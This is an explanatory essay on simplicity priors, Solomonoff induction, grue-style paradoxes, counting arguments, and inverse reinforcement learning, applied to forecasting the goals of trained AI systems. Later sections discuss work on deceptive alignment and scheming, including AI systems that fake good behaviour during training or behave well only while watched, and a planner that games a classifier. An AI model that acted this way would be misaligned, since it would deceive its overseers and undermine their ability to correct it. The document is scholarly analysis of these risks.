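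Solomonoff prediction gives shorter programs more prior weight, but this does not solve the grue problem, because which program is shorter depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows this with a run of ten zeros. In Python, the program that keeps printing zeros is shorter than the one that switches to ones. On a machine Neth calls "gruesome", the program that switches is shorter, so the prior favours a one as the next digit.

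The defenders answer that the disagreement is temporary. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, grant that for any continuation of a short sequence, some universal machine predicts it. As the sequence gets longer, though, the predictions depend less and less on the machine. They add that a learner can avoid starting with a short sequence by putting existing knowledge, even all of science, before the new data.

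Where the data distinguish the hypotheses, this works remarkably fast. Treat the two coin goals as hypotheses about what earns reward, and give each a starting weight of 2^(−K). On U the odds are then 2^10, about 1,000 to 1, in favour of going right. On V they are 2^20, about a million to 1, in favour of the coin. Evidence changes odds by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if one goal is right ÷ probability of the data if the other is).

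Suppose the designers move the coin away from the right-hand end, and the learner treats the record of rewards as 99 per cent reliable. Each level with the coin moved multiplies the odds in favour of the coin by 99. Two such levels multiply them by 9,801, which turns odds of 1,000 to 1 against the coin into nearly 10 to 1 for it. The learner on U then agrees with the learner on V.

If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both goals give the data the same probability, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. However many such levels are added, the odds stay where they began, at 1,000 to 1 for going right on U and a million to 1 for the coin on V.

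The convergence results still hold here because they concern predictions about the sequence the learner observes. The two learners make the same predictions about reward on levels where the coin is at the right-hand end, and disagree only about levels they haven't seen. Prepending all of science to the data would help if it contained something that distinguished the two goals, as game manuals might. Otherwise, it would lengthen the sequence without changing the relative odds of the goals.

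*Law without law* (Müller, 2019) discusses Goodman's riddle within a theory of physics built on Solomonoff's prior. Müller proves that if a computer can check a regularity, and the regularity has held for long enough, it will very probably continue to hold. This applies equally to "the last bit is 1" and to "the last bit is 1 up to step N and 0 afterwards". He explains that the theorem describes only the long run, and that the simpler regularity becomes stable sooner, so at step N one should expect another 1. His explanation assumes a machine on which the switching rule is longer, but for any given N there are universal machines on which it isn't. Müller accepts this. He allows any universal machine, as long as whoever picks it keeps it, and counts as predictions of the theory only what all universal machines agree on. That may be enough for a physicist with an endless stream of observations,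 but it doesn't help designers predict what an agent will do with the first moved coin.

Defenders also face the dilemma of Neth's title. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly. Programs can approximate it, but two approximations may not converge on the same predictions, however much data they get. So a defender can either keep a prior that no one can compute, or use an approximation and lose the convergence that answered the charge of arbitrariness.

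Sterkenburg gives a short argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that for every predictor a computer can run, there is a pattern it cannot learn. A computer can generate a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and then writing down a bit to which the predictor gave no more than one half. The sequence has a pattern because a computer can produce it, but the predictor will never learn it. Every real learner, including any built to approximate Solomonoff's, therefore has an inductive bias that fails somewhere.

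### The search for a natural machine

Simplicity realists, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls them, think that simplicity is objective and that V measures it badly. They need a test that shows this without taking U as the standard. Müller tried to find one based on how hard machines are to imitate. V needs only one bit to imitate U, but U needs at least 29 bits to imitate V. Perhaps contrived machines are generally hard to imitate, and one could measure how natural a machine is by how easily other machines can imitate it.

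He made this precise with a random walk. Once a universal machine has read a single bit, it behaves like some machine, possibly a different one. V, for example, behaves like U once it has read a 1. At each step of the walk, a coin toss chooses the next bit, excluding any choice that would lead to a machine that isn't universal. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine converged, that share would measure the machine's naturalness. Averaging over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give every string a probability and a complexity that didn't depend on choosing a particular machine.

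The walk does not settle into stable shares. Müller showed this by constructing an endless chain of universal machines in which the i-th machine reads i bits. If all of them are zeros, it turns into an ordinary reference machine; otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. The probabilities of moving along the chain are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and their product is about 0.289. A walk that starts on the chain therefore has at least a 28 per cent chance of never leaving it.

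Restricting the walk to a smaller set of machines can fix this. Müller describes infinite sets for which this works, such as one in which a special reset word makes every machine behave like a fixed machine U. But someone has to choose the set. Müller shows that if one set works, so does the set obtained by applying any computable renaming to everything its machines print. One such renaming swaps the string for the coin goal with the string for the go-right goal. If the original set made going right more probable, the renamed set makes the coin more probable by the same amount, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either set.

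The symmetry between green and grue also appears here between whole families of computers. In Müller's physical interpretation, describing the complexity of a box of gas requires first encoding the positions and speeds of its particles as a string, and there are many ways to do so, each a renaming of the others. He concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constant will run into this ambiguity. His theorems cover only his own construction, so the wider claim rests on an argument by analogy, though a strong one.

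Averaging over all universal machines with some other set of weights doesn't help either, because the weights then have to be chosen instead of the machine. Young proves that these averages form the same class of predictors as Solomonoff's, so each average is equivalent to the Solomonoff prior of some single machine.

Sterkenburg goes further and doubts that simplicity explains the success of Solomonoff's method at all. The method seems to vindicate Occam's razor because it gives shorter programs more probability. But if the machines read tosses of a biased coin instead of a fair one, a program's probability also depends on how many ones it contains, and the family of predictors is still the same. The predictors are reliable because they give some weight to every hypothesis in an enormous class. Suppose the loss at each step is the logarithm of 1 over the probability given to what happened.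 A predictor that mixes many hypotheses, and gives one of them a starting weight of 1/1,024, will lose in total at most 10 bits more than that hypothesis would have lost on its own. This bound holds whether the favoured hypotheses are short, long or chosen at random.

This removes much of the practical advice people hope to get from the theory. According to Sterkenburg, any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction on a suitably chosen machine, so telling engineers to approximate it rules out no computable method. Someone may find independent reasons to prefer one machine, but he suspects these would be arguments for a particular inductive bias, and he thinks it would be more useful to argue about the bias directly.

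### Counting goals instead of measuring them

Some forecasts about what AI systems will want seem to avoid this problem by counting goals. The argument is that only a few goals match what the designers intended, while a great many others would earn the same reward, so training will probably produce one of the others. This requires a rule for turning numbers of goals into probabilities, usually the *principle of indifference*, which gives each possibility equal probability unless there is a reason to favour some.

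The principle treats every possibility on a list as equally likely, but there is more than one way to draw up the list. The standard illustration is a paradox named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. It concerns the probability that a chord drawn at random in a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- If one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3.
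- If one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2.
- If one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly, but over different things, and "at random" doesn't say which to use.

Goals behave in the same way. If the list contains "fetch the coin" and "go to the right-hand end", each gets a share of 1/2. But going right could mean touching the right-hand wall, getting as far from the start as possible, or pressing the right-hand button until the level ends. If those are separate entries, the coin's share falls to 1/4. Fetching the coin could also mean standing where the coin is, making it disappear from the screen, or raising the number on the coin counter. If those are separate entries too, the two goals have equal shares again. Both goals can be split further in this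 way indefinitely.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, use the problem against one such forecast, that advanced systems will probably pretend to share their designers' aims. Their objection doesn't depend on whether the forecast is right. They show that a parallel argument leads to a false conclusion about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions fit the examples. Hardly any of them add correctly elsewhere. Judging by this count, we would expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new ones, but real networks generalise to new sums.

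Networks can also fit their training examples and still fail on new ones, though ordinary training seldom produces such networks. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data and got ones that were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is invalid. They also consider a weaker version from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who would apply it only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. That would settle which list to use if people agreed about what is fundamental. Someone who thinks that a system's goals explain its behaviour will start from a list of goals. Belrose and Pope reject that starting point because they think that talk of goals merely summarises behaviour.

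Defenders of counting reply that the parallel argument counts functions when it should count algorithms, meaning the programs that compute those functions. If some data points lie on a straight line, only one line passes through them, along with a vast number of irregular curves. But a vast number of programs also draw that line, because the shortest one can be padded with comments or other idle code. A program that stores an arbitrary value for every point has much less room left for padding. Counting programs therefore favours the line and removes the absurd prediction about memorising.

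The reply answers the parallel argument, but its result still depends on the choice of machine. Suppose that the input is a string of 100 bits and that the machine stops reading when it reaches the end of a program. On U, the 20-bit program for going right leaves 80 bits free, so 2^80 of the possible strings begin with it, while only 2^70 begin with the 30-bit program for the coin. Leaving aside longer programs for the same goals, the odds favor going right by 1,024 to 1. On V, 2^99 strings begin with the coin's one-bit program and 2^79 begin with the 21-bit program for going right, so the odds favor the coin by 1,048,576 to 1. The simplicity weights gave the same odds, because 2^(−K) is the share of strings that begin with the shortest program. Counting algorithms applies the principle of indifference to the bits on an input tape, and what those bits mean depends on the machine that reads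 them.

People who count algorithms can fairly say that they use such machines only as a stand-in for whatever deep learning does. Their critics answer that nobody trains a network by filling a tape with random bits, and that a count made on one system doesn't necessarily apply to another that works very differently. For a neural network, the obvious things to count are the settings of its weights and how often training reaches each one. The architecture then takes the place of U, because it determines how many of those settings give the network the goal of fetching the coin.

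## Inferring a person's preferences from behaviour

Measuring or counting goals requires knowing which part of a system is its goal, but people usually see only the system's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function, which scores its actions, and learns to score well. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists have long worked on the same problem, and that both fields assume people act to maximise an expected reward. In one project they describe, researchers used this assumption to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommending routes based on those preferences improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

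People forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge odds, so their behaviour does not always reflect what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that an observer who does not know how rational a person is cannot infer what that person wants, even with complete knowledge of their behaviour and a preference for simple explanations.

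### Splitting behaviour in two

Their argument needs four definitions:

- A *policy* π assigns an action to each situation.
- A *reward function* R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1.
- A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy. All of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes belong to the planner.
- A planner and a reward form a *compatible pair* for π if p(R) = π.

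The observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so watching for longer can't help.

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. So no behaviour rules out any reward function unless one already knows something about the planner.

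Consider a person who always chooses tea over coffee. The natural explanation is that she likes tea and is sensible enough to order it. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other pairs directly from the policy, which they call degenerate:

| Planner | Reward | Why she chooses tea | What a helper who trusts this pair would serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The planner always picks tea | Anything |
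| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Tea scores 1 and coffee 0 | Tea |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Tea scores −1 and coffee 0 | Coffee |

The greedy pair looks like the natural explanation until she makes a mistake. Suppose she forgets that she hates the tea at a particular café and orders it again. Under the natural explanation, this is an error, and a good helper would have stopped her. Under the greedy pair, she gets the maximum reward, because its reward function rewards whatever she does.

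A helper who picks the wrong pair can do a lot of harm. The *regret* of a policy is the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that this one earns. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a bound that applies here because compatibility excludes no reward function. For every policy π that the helper might follow,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret. With a single drink to serve, the worst possible regret is 2, which comes from serving a drink worth −1 when the other was worth 1. A helper who always serves tea risks a regret of 2, but one who tosses a coin has an expected regret of 1 when one drink is worth 1 and the other −1, and no rule for serving can guarantee less.

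### Adding a preference for simplicity

Results of this kind usually lose their force once some hypotheses start out more probable than others. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore give each pair a Kolmogorov complexity and ask whether the simplest compatible pair is the true one. They rely on six basic operations:

1. Take a planner and attach the zero reward.
2. Take a reward and attach the greedy planner.
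3. Take a pair and apply the planner to the reward, which gives a policy.
4. Take a pair and reverse both signs, where the reversed planner −p does with R what p does with −R.
5. Take a policy and make the indifferent planner that always returns it.
6. Take a policy and make the reward for following it.

Each operation takes only a few lines in an ordinary programming language. Operation 3 turns the simplest compatible pair into the policy. From the policy, operations 5 and 1 give the indifferent pair, and operations 6 and 2 give the greedy pair, which operation 4 turns into the anti-greedy one. If these chains of operations never add more than c bits, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest. For example, if the simplest pair takes 1,000 bits and c is 50, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,050.

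Operation 4 also works on the true pair. If the tea drinker likes tea and is good at getting what she likes, the hypothesis that she dislikes tea and is equally good at getting what she dislikes fits all the same behaviour and takes at most c more bits to describe. Reversing the signs again restores the original pair, much as translating from green to grue and back does.

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner allows the other two.

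### What the word "reasonable" carries

Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their result fails in some languages. Someone could choose a language that encodes the true pair as "0" and gives every other pair an enormously long code. The invariance theorem doesn't forbid this, because its constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore restrict the result to languages that are *c-reasonable*, meaning that each of the chains above, and the reversal of signs, adds at most c bits. They call a language reasonable if it is c-reasonable for a c "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

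This demand is modest because it doesn't require picking a single correct language. It excludes the "0" language, where going from the true pair to a degenerate one adds a huge number of bits. But it comes very close to assuming the conclusion, because calling a language c-reasonable already means that it can't make the degenerate pairs much longer than the true one. The argument therefore depends on the claim that ordinary languages have a small c, which is plausible because a program can search for the largest number with a short loop.

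Even when c is small, a simplicity prior can favour the true pair. A language could have a one-letter name for the true pair and let programs build on that name, so that all the operations would still be short to write. The degenerate pairs might then be 10 bits longer than the true pair, so the prior would favour the true pair by 1,024 to 1, and no observation of behaviour could change those odds. The theorem therefore shows that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any other pair that fits the behaviour, but not that they are simpler than the true pair.

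Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a pair that matches human judgements about rationality is much more complex than the minimum, because it contains information that the policy lacks. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each offer was due to bias, and why the bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, no behaviour counts as biased. Judgements about what counts as bias also vary between cultures and people, and sometimes one person changes their mind after hearing an argument, so a reasonable pair needs extra bits to specify which judgements it matches.

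Critics reply that the true pair can be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if that is how the brain generates it. They also think the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, which nobody concludes, because a physicist could split the history of the universe into empty initial conditions and a law listing everything that happens. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it has less force against the reversed pair, which stays within c bits of the true pair even if the true pair is the simplest of all. Two minus signs that cancel inside a physical theory are harmless because people use the theory as a whole, whereas a helper takes the reward out of the pair and acts on it alone.

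### The goal of an agent that goes right

In the earlier example, the agent ignores a moved coin and runs to the right-hand end. One explanation is that its goal is to go right and it plans well. Another is that its goal is to fetch the coin, but its planner includes a fixed belief that coins are always at the right-hand end. A third is that it has no goal and simply runs right. All three can match its behaviour on every level of the game.

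The complexity of a goal is undefined until someone has divided the behaviour into a goal and a planner, so simplicity depends on that division even before anyone chooses a description language. On the invented machine U, going right took 20 bits and fetching the coin took 30, but those figures leave out the planners. The third explanation has the simplest goal of all, because its reward is zero.

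The online essay *counting arguments in ai safety* makes a similar point by comparing descriptions of minds to maps. Describing a complicated mind by its goals and world model projects it onto a simpler space, which distorts proportions, just as a Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

Someone who only wants to predict the agent's behaviour can skip the decomposition and compare whole policies. The decomposition matters when something else about the agent changes. If further training corrects the false belief about coins, an agent of the second kind will start fetching them, while one of the first kind will keep running to the end. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats reward as one part of an agent's world model, which behaviour only partly determines. It analyses which actions remain possible in a new situation, given what the observer doesn't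 know about that model.

### Whether there is a goal to find

The third explanation of the coin agent, that it has no goal, is close to Belrose and Pope's view of AI systems in general. On this view, which they call *goal reductionism*, a system learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may then find it convenient to summarise the result as a goal. They call the opposing view *goal realism*, which holds that a system has a goal somewhere inside it and that this goal explains its behaviour. Some forecasters go further and imagine a "goal slot" whose contents could be replaced while the rest of the system went on planning as well as before.

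Their first argument is that a separate goal slot is inefficient. A system with one has to keep information that is useful only for other possible goals, and a network trained as a whole for one task usually does better than one built from reusable parts. Their second argument is that an explicit inner objective may be a poor predictor of behaviour. They imagine hospital software that uses a language model to generate many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. If the software searched through more and more plans, they expect it would find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but would not blackmail the administrator into cancelling surgery.

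Belrose and Pope also discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about a frog that snaps at flies. In the frog's world small black dots are usually flies, so evolution could not have selected for aiming at flies rather than at dots. They answer that there is no precise inner aim for evolution to select. Evolution has the easier task of producing frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and Belrose and Pope think training has the same task. Their answer removes the puzzle about the frog's mind, but designers can't use it to predict what an agent will do in an unlikely situation, where pursuing a proxy and pursuing the intended objective lead to different behaviour.

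Critics have also replied to the other arguments. They argue that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet organisms are highly modular. A person who buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there has an explicit goal, and any good explanation of the purchase would include it. A reductionist could also identify goals with mechanisms inside the system instead of patterns in its behaviour. Some critics add that one general search method is shorter than a separate solution to every problem, so whatever makes networks generalise may also favour general search. They concede that nobody has yet defined "search" well enough to prove this.

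The tea drinker example reveals a weakness in one of Belrose and Pope's supporting arguments. They say that a change in goals that doesn't change behaviour in any scenario would have no practical consequences. The true pair and its reversal produce the same behaviour in every scenario, yet a helper relying on one would serve tea and a helper relying on the other would serve coffee. Still, if reductionists are right about a given network, its simplest goal is just the simplest summary of its behaviour, which depends on how one summarises. If realism about goals is right, there is at least a correct decomposition, though measuring the goal would still require a language.

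### What assumptions about the planner can recover

People constantly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and weren't learned from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because the assumptions concern what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are likely. They hope a few simple ones will be enough. One candidate is that people usually get more of what they want than of what they don't, which would exclude the reversed pair. Asking the tea drinker what she likes still requires assumptions, because her answer is another piece of behaviour and an anti-greedy planner would give the same answer.

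Most later results assume a planner and ask how much of the reward behaviour then reveals. A common choice is the *soft-optimal* planner, which takes better actions more often but keeps some randomness. For this planner, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem showing that behaviour determines the reward only up to *potential shaping*. Let Φ assign any number to each situation, and let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. Then the reward r produces the same behaviour as

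r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)],

where E[Φ(s′)] is the average of Φ over the situations that may follow action a in situation s. It is like charging a fee to enter each room and refunding it with interest on the way out. Over a whole run the extra terms add up, on average, to Φ of the starting situation, which no choice can affect.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much more general environments and shows that the reward can also be anything in situations that never occur. If the coin never moves in training, the agent's behaviour there doesn't constrain its reward on levels where the coin is somewhere else.

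*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reintroduces simplicity after fixing the planner. It narrows down the remaining rewards by assuming, for example, that the reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. This is a much easier task for a simplicity prior than the one Armstrong and Mindermann considered, although whether a reward is sparse can depend on how situations and actions are listed.

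The choice of planner also determines how much one can learn about the strength of a preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still finding out what they like. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero, behaviour can reveal at most the best action in each situation. Someone who soon settles on tea may like it slightly more than coffee or vastly more. If the observer instead assumes that the learner's choices approach a *Boltzmann-rational* pattern, they can recover the whole reward R, provided its total is fixed. In this pattern, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(βR), where β measures rationality.

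For example, if someone chooses tea over coffee nine times out of ten and β is 1, tea is worth about 2.2 more than coffee, because the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. If β is 2, the gap is half as large. If β is −1, coffee is worth about 2.2 more than tea, and the person usually chooses the drink they value less. The formula gives the same frequencies in all three cases because the frequencies depend only on β times R. Abdel Sadek and colleagues exclude the third case by assuming that β is never negative, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

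Some researchers try to infer part of the planner too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers an agent for whom paying attention is costly. An analyst who sees the agent's choices in two or more environments can infer a set of possible utilities and a set of possible attention costs, but only by assuming that the agent trades off utility against attention cost optimally. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that exact recovery of a player's reward can be impossible when an observer sees only one fixed pair of policies in a game. It instead seeks a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses as the true one.

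### Looking inside

Access to an agent's internals can narrow down its possible preferences where behaviour can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were even better, and she calls. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. Both explanations fit the call, even though the two rewards are exact opposites in this hand.

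Now suppose we can read the program she follows. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. If she follows the first, she seems to want money, and if she follows the second, she seems to want Bob. We learn more from the program than we could from her action, but we are relying on the variable names. If the variable labelled "chance of winning" actually tracked her chance of losing, the conclusions would be reversed. A trained network has no such labels, so we have to work out what its internal quantities stand for before we can read a goal from its weights.

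## Goals stated in a model's own concepts

A trained network already encodes coins, directions and whatever else it deals with in some way, and any goal it acquires has to use that encoding. So perhaps a goal's simplicity should be measured by the length of its description in the network's own encoding, rather than in Python or on the invented machine U. This would avoid having someone outside the system choose the description language, which looks arbitrary. The proposal requires only that each network have its own language, which researchers could in principle discover, and not that simplicity be objective.

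### What "simple" can mean for a network

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith complains that people who argue from simplicity are often vague about what they mean by it. He separates three meanings:

- *Re-writing simplicity* is the length of the program one would get by re-writing the network's algorithm in a language such as Python.
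- *Parameter simplicity* depends on how many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, the network uses to encode the algorithm.
- *Trivial simplicity* is just a high prior probability.

Re-writing simplicity is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity and has the same weakness, which is that it depends on the choice of programming language. It also assumes that the network carries out a more abstract procedure that one could write down separately. If it doesn't, the re-written program might be little more than a copy of the network.

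Carlsmith often uses parameter simplicity, because training has a limited number of parameters to work with. If a goal takes up fewer of them, the rest can be used for other computations that earn reward. He leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity, which is a significant gap because one parameter can take part in many computations at once. The count also depends on the network, so two architectures could rank the same two goals differently, just as U and V do.

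Trivial simplicity explains nothing, because any set of prior preferences can be described as a preference for simplicity, as Ebtekar and colleagues noted. Carlsmith warns against confusing trivial simplicity with Occam's razor, which is supposed to be a claim that could be false.

He suspects that the Levin bound, which people cite to show that networks favour simple functions, is trivial in the same way. Roughly, a network with random parameters computes a function f with probability at most 2^(−K(f) + c), where c is a constant. In the summary he read, the proof takes the distribution over functions that random parameters produce and gives the more probable functions shorter codes, which would work for any distribution. He hasn't studied the result closely, and he finds experiments with an independent measure of simplicity more informative.

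Carlsmith introduced the name *simplicity realism* in an earlier essay on the universal distribution, a Solomonoff-style prior. Ruling out contrived universal machines by allowing only simple ones leads to a regress, because the length of a machine's description depends on yet another machine. A realist stops the regress by holding that simplicity is a real feature of things, which the various measures all track imperfectly. The measures often agree, which supports realism, but they could also agree because similar people devised them for similar purposes. Carlsmith prefers not to assume that realism is true.

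A realist may be able to explain why successful learners are biased towards simple beliefs: the patterns in the world are simple, so learners that favour simple patterns do well. This explanation doesn't extend to goals unless there are moral facts. Without them, a goal has nothing to match, so it can't be more accurate for being simple. Carlsmith compares a training process that favours simple goals to a person who thinks there are no moral facts but prefers a simple morality because simple theories tend to be right about other things.

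### Paying for the world model first

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) divides a model into a world model, a procedure for finding good actions and an objective. The model's complexity is roughly the sum of the complexities of these three parts. Any model that performs well on hard tasks needs much the same world model and procedure, so any difference in complexity between two such models comes mainly from their objectives. He argues that the designers' objective adds its full complexity to a model, while an objective such as getting gold coins or stamps adds very little. Belrose and Pope reject the separate "goal slot" that this picture includes, and Carlsmith also doubts that real networks divide so cleanly.

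Robert Kirk objected in a comment on the post that the objective doesn't need a second copy of anything. If the world model already includes a concept of what the designers want, the objective can simply refer to it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger wrote with others, measures goals in this way, by their length "given a good world model". This is the *conditional complexity* of a goal. For a goal g and a world model w,

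K_U(g | w) = the smallest length of any p such that U(p, w) = g,

where U(p, w) is what the machine U prints if it can consult w while it runs the program p. By this measure, predicting the next word is a cheap goal for a language model, because nearly all the difficulty lies in modelling the world that the text describes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* rates it as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. Carlsmith doesn't see why it should be importantly simpler than the goal of getting reward.

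He also puts numbers on these costs, starting with the cost of having a concept at all. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters, that at most 1 per cent of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model has at least 10,000 such concepts. (An unabridged dictionary has about 500,000 words.) Then

(10^12 × 0.01) ÷ 10,000 = 1,000,000,

so honesty should cost at most about a million parameters. A rival goal that cost a single parameter would save 999,999 of them, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

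Carlsmith calls this estimate conservative. It is an average, so the concept of honesty could take up more capacity, and it assumes that each parameter belongs to only one concept. The 1 per cent is also a guess, though even at 10 per cent, each concept would take up only a hundred-thousandth of the model's capacity on average.

Giving a model a simpler goal than honesty saves little complexity, because a model that predicts what people say and do needs a concept of honesty whether or not honesty is its goal. The relevant measure is the extra complexity of turning the concept into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent. But once a model has both concepts, its goal can take the form "go for that", with a pointer to one of them, and it isn't obvious that a pointer to wabi-sabi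 has to be longer.

His second estimate limits how much pointers can differ in length. Suppose the world model contains 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion. Each can have its own 50-bit string, so an efficient scheme needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average. Even if some goal took no bits to specify, a goal with an average pointer would take at most 50 more. At one parameter per bit, 50 bits is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. A million times as many concepts would add only 20 bits.

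How much a 50-bit difference in simplicity matters depends on how training favours simplicity. If simpler goals help only by freeing parameters for other uses, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion will make almost no difference. But if training picked goals with weights of 2^(−K), as in Solomonoff's prior, where K is a goal's complexity in bits, it would favour the simpler goal by about a quadrillion to one. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to assume that training picks models in proportion to their simplicity, but does not assume this himself.

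Conditioning on a world model also makes simplicity rankings of goals more fragile, because two goals are only sure to keep their order under a change of description language if the gap between them is large. Goals whose full descriptions differ by thousands of bits may differ by only a few bits when each can be specified by a pointer into the world model. A small change in how pointers are encoded can then reverse their order.

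### Rearranging the store

Carlsmith considers a model with an internal database of concepts, in which pleasure is the 15th entry and wabi-sabi the 125,355th. Written in binary, the first address has 4 digits and the second has 17, so pleasure takes 13 fewer bits to specify as a goal, ignoring the few extra bits that mark where an address ends. If we swap the two entries and correct every reference to them elsewhere in the model, its predictions and both concepts stay the same, but wabi-sabi now takes 13 fewer bits than pleasure.

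The same is true of the coin goals. If "coin" is at address 6 and "right-hand end" at address 700, their pointers take 3 and 10 bits, and swapping the addresses makes the proxy shorter to state than the intended objective. Swapping the addresses in any layout where the coin has the shorter pointer gives the right-hand end the same advantage, so each concept has the shorter pointer in equally many possible layouts. In the rest, the two pointers are equally long. The length of a pointer therefore reflects where the concept is stored, much as the coin's short codeword on V reflects how someone built V.

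Carlsmith mentions a store in which concepts that take fewer parameters to represent also get lower addresses, but he notes that one would have to explain why the two should go together. An engineer who wanted to save space would give the shortest addresses to the concepts that the model uses most. A concept used in one lookup in 8 would get a 3-bit address, and one used in one lookup in 1,024 would get a 10-bit address. A shorter address would then mean that the concept had come up more often. This is close to Goodman's entrenchment, with the network's training in place of a community's history.

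Carlsmith points out that if relevance in training makes a goal simpler for a model to represent, it should also make the designers' goal simpler, since training is all about that goal. If relevance doesn't have this effect, strange predictions follow. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model with a detailed knowledge of physics. A strong enough preference for simple goals could then turn the model into a hydrogen maximiser even though its training was entirely about gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. He also suggests that "threat" seems a simpler concept to people than "hydrogen" because threats mattered more in the environment where humans evolved.

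The store offers some protection against invented predicates. Fetching and fleaving the coin are the same behavior throughout training, so the game alone would not lead a model to form a separate concept of fleaving. The model would have to build that goal from its concepts of fetching, leaving and training, which takes at least 30 bits with 10-bit pointers, compared with 10 for fetching. But this protection disappears if the store already has a single entry for such a predicate. A language model may well have a single concept for behaving well only while someone is watching, in which case a switching goal would also need only one pointer.

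Carlsmith warns against relying on the database picture. A network has no numbered addresses, and turning a concept into a goal means changing parameters until that concept steers behaviour. Nobody can calculate the size of the required change from the concept's definition, though researchers have begun to measure such changes in fine-tuned language models.

### In which language are human values complex?

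Long before large language models, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others argued that human values are complex, meaning that no short program can specify what people want. A machine with the goal of keeping everyone smiling could achieve it by paralysing their faces, and ruling out that method would still leave many other bad ones. They were arguing about what a system would have to contain to want the right things, and did not deny that a capable system could learn to predict what people want.

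The claim is very plausible in the language of physics, or in a programming language without ready-made concepts. (A machine like V could give human values a one-bit name, but only because someone had already built the long description into it.) Conditional complexity makes it much less clear. For human values v and a world model w,

K_U(v) ≤ K_U(w) + K_U(v | w) + c.

The left side can be enormous even when K_U(v | w) is only a few dozen bits, because the world model contains the rest of the information. So human values can be very complex when written out in full but take only a few bits to specify for a model that already has the concept.

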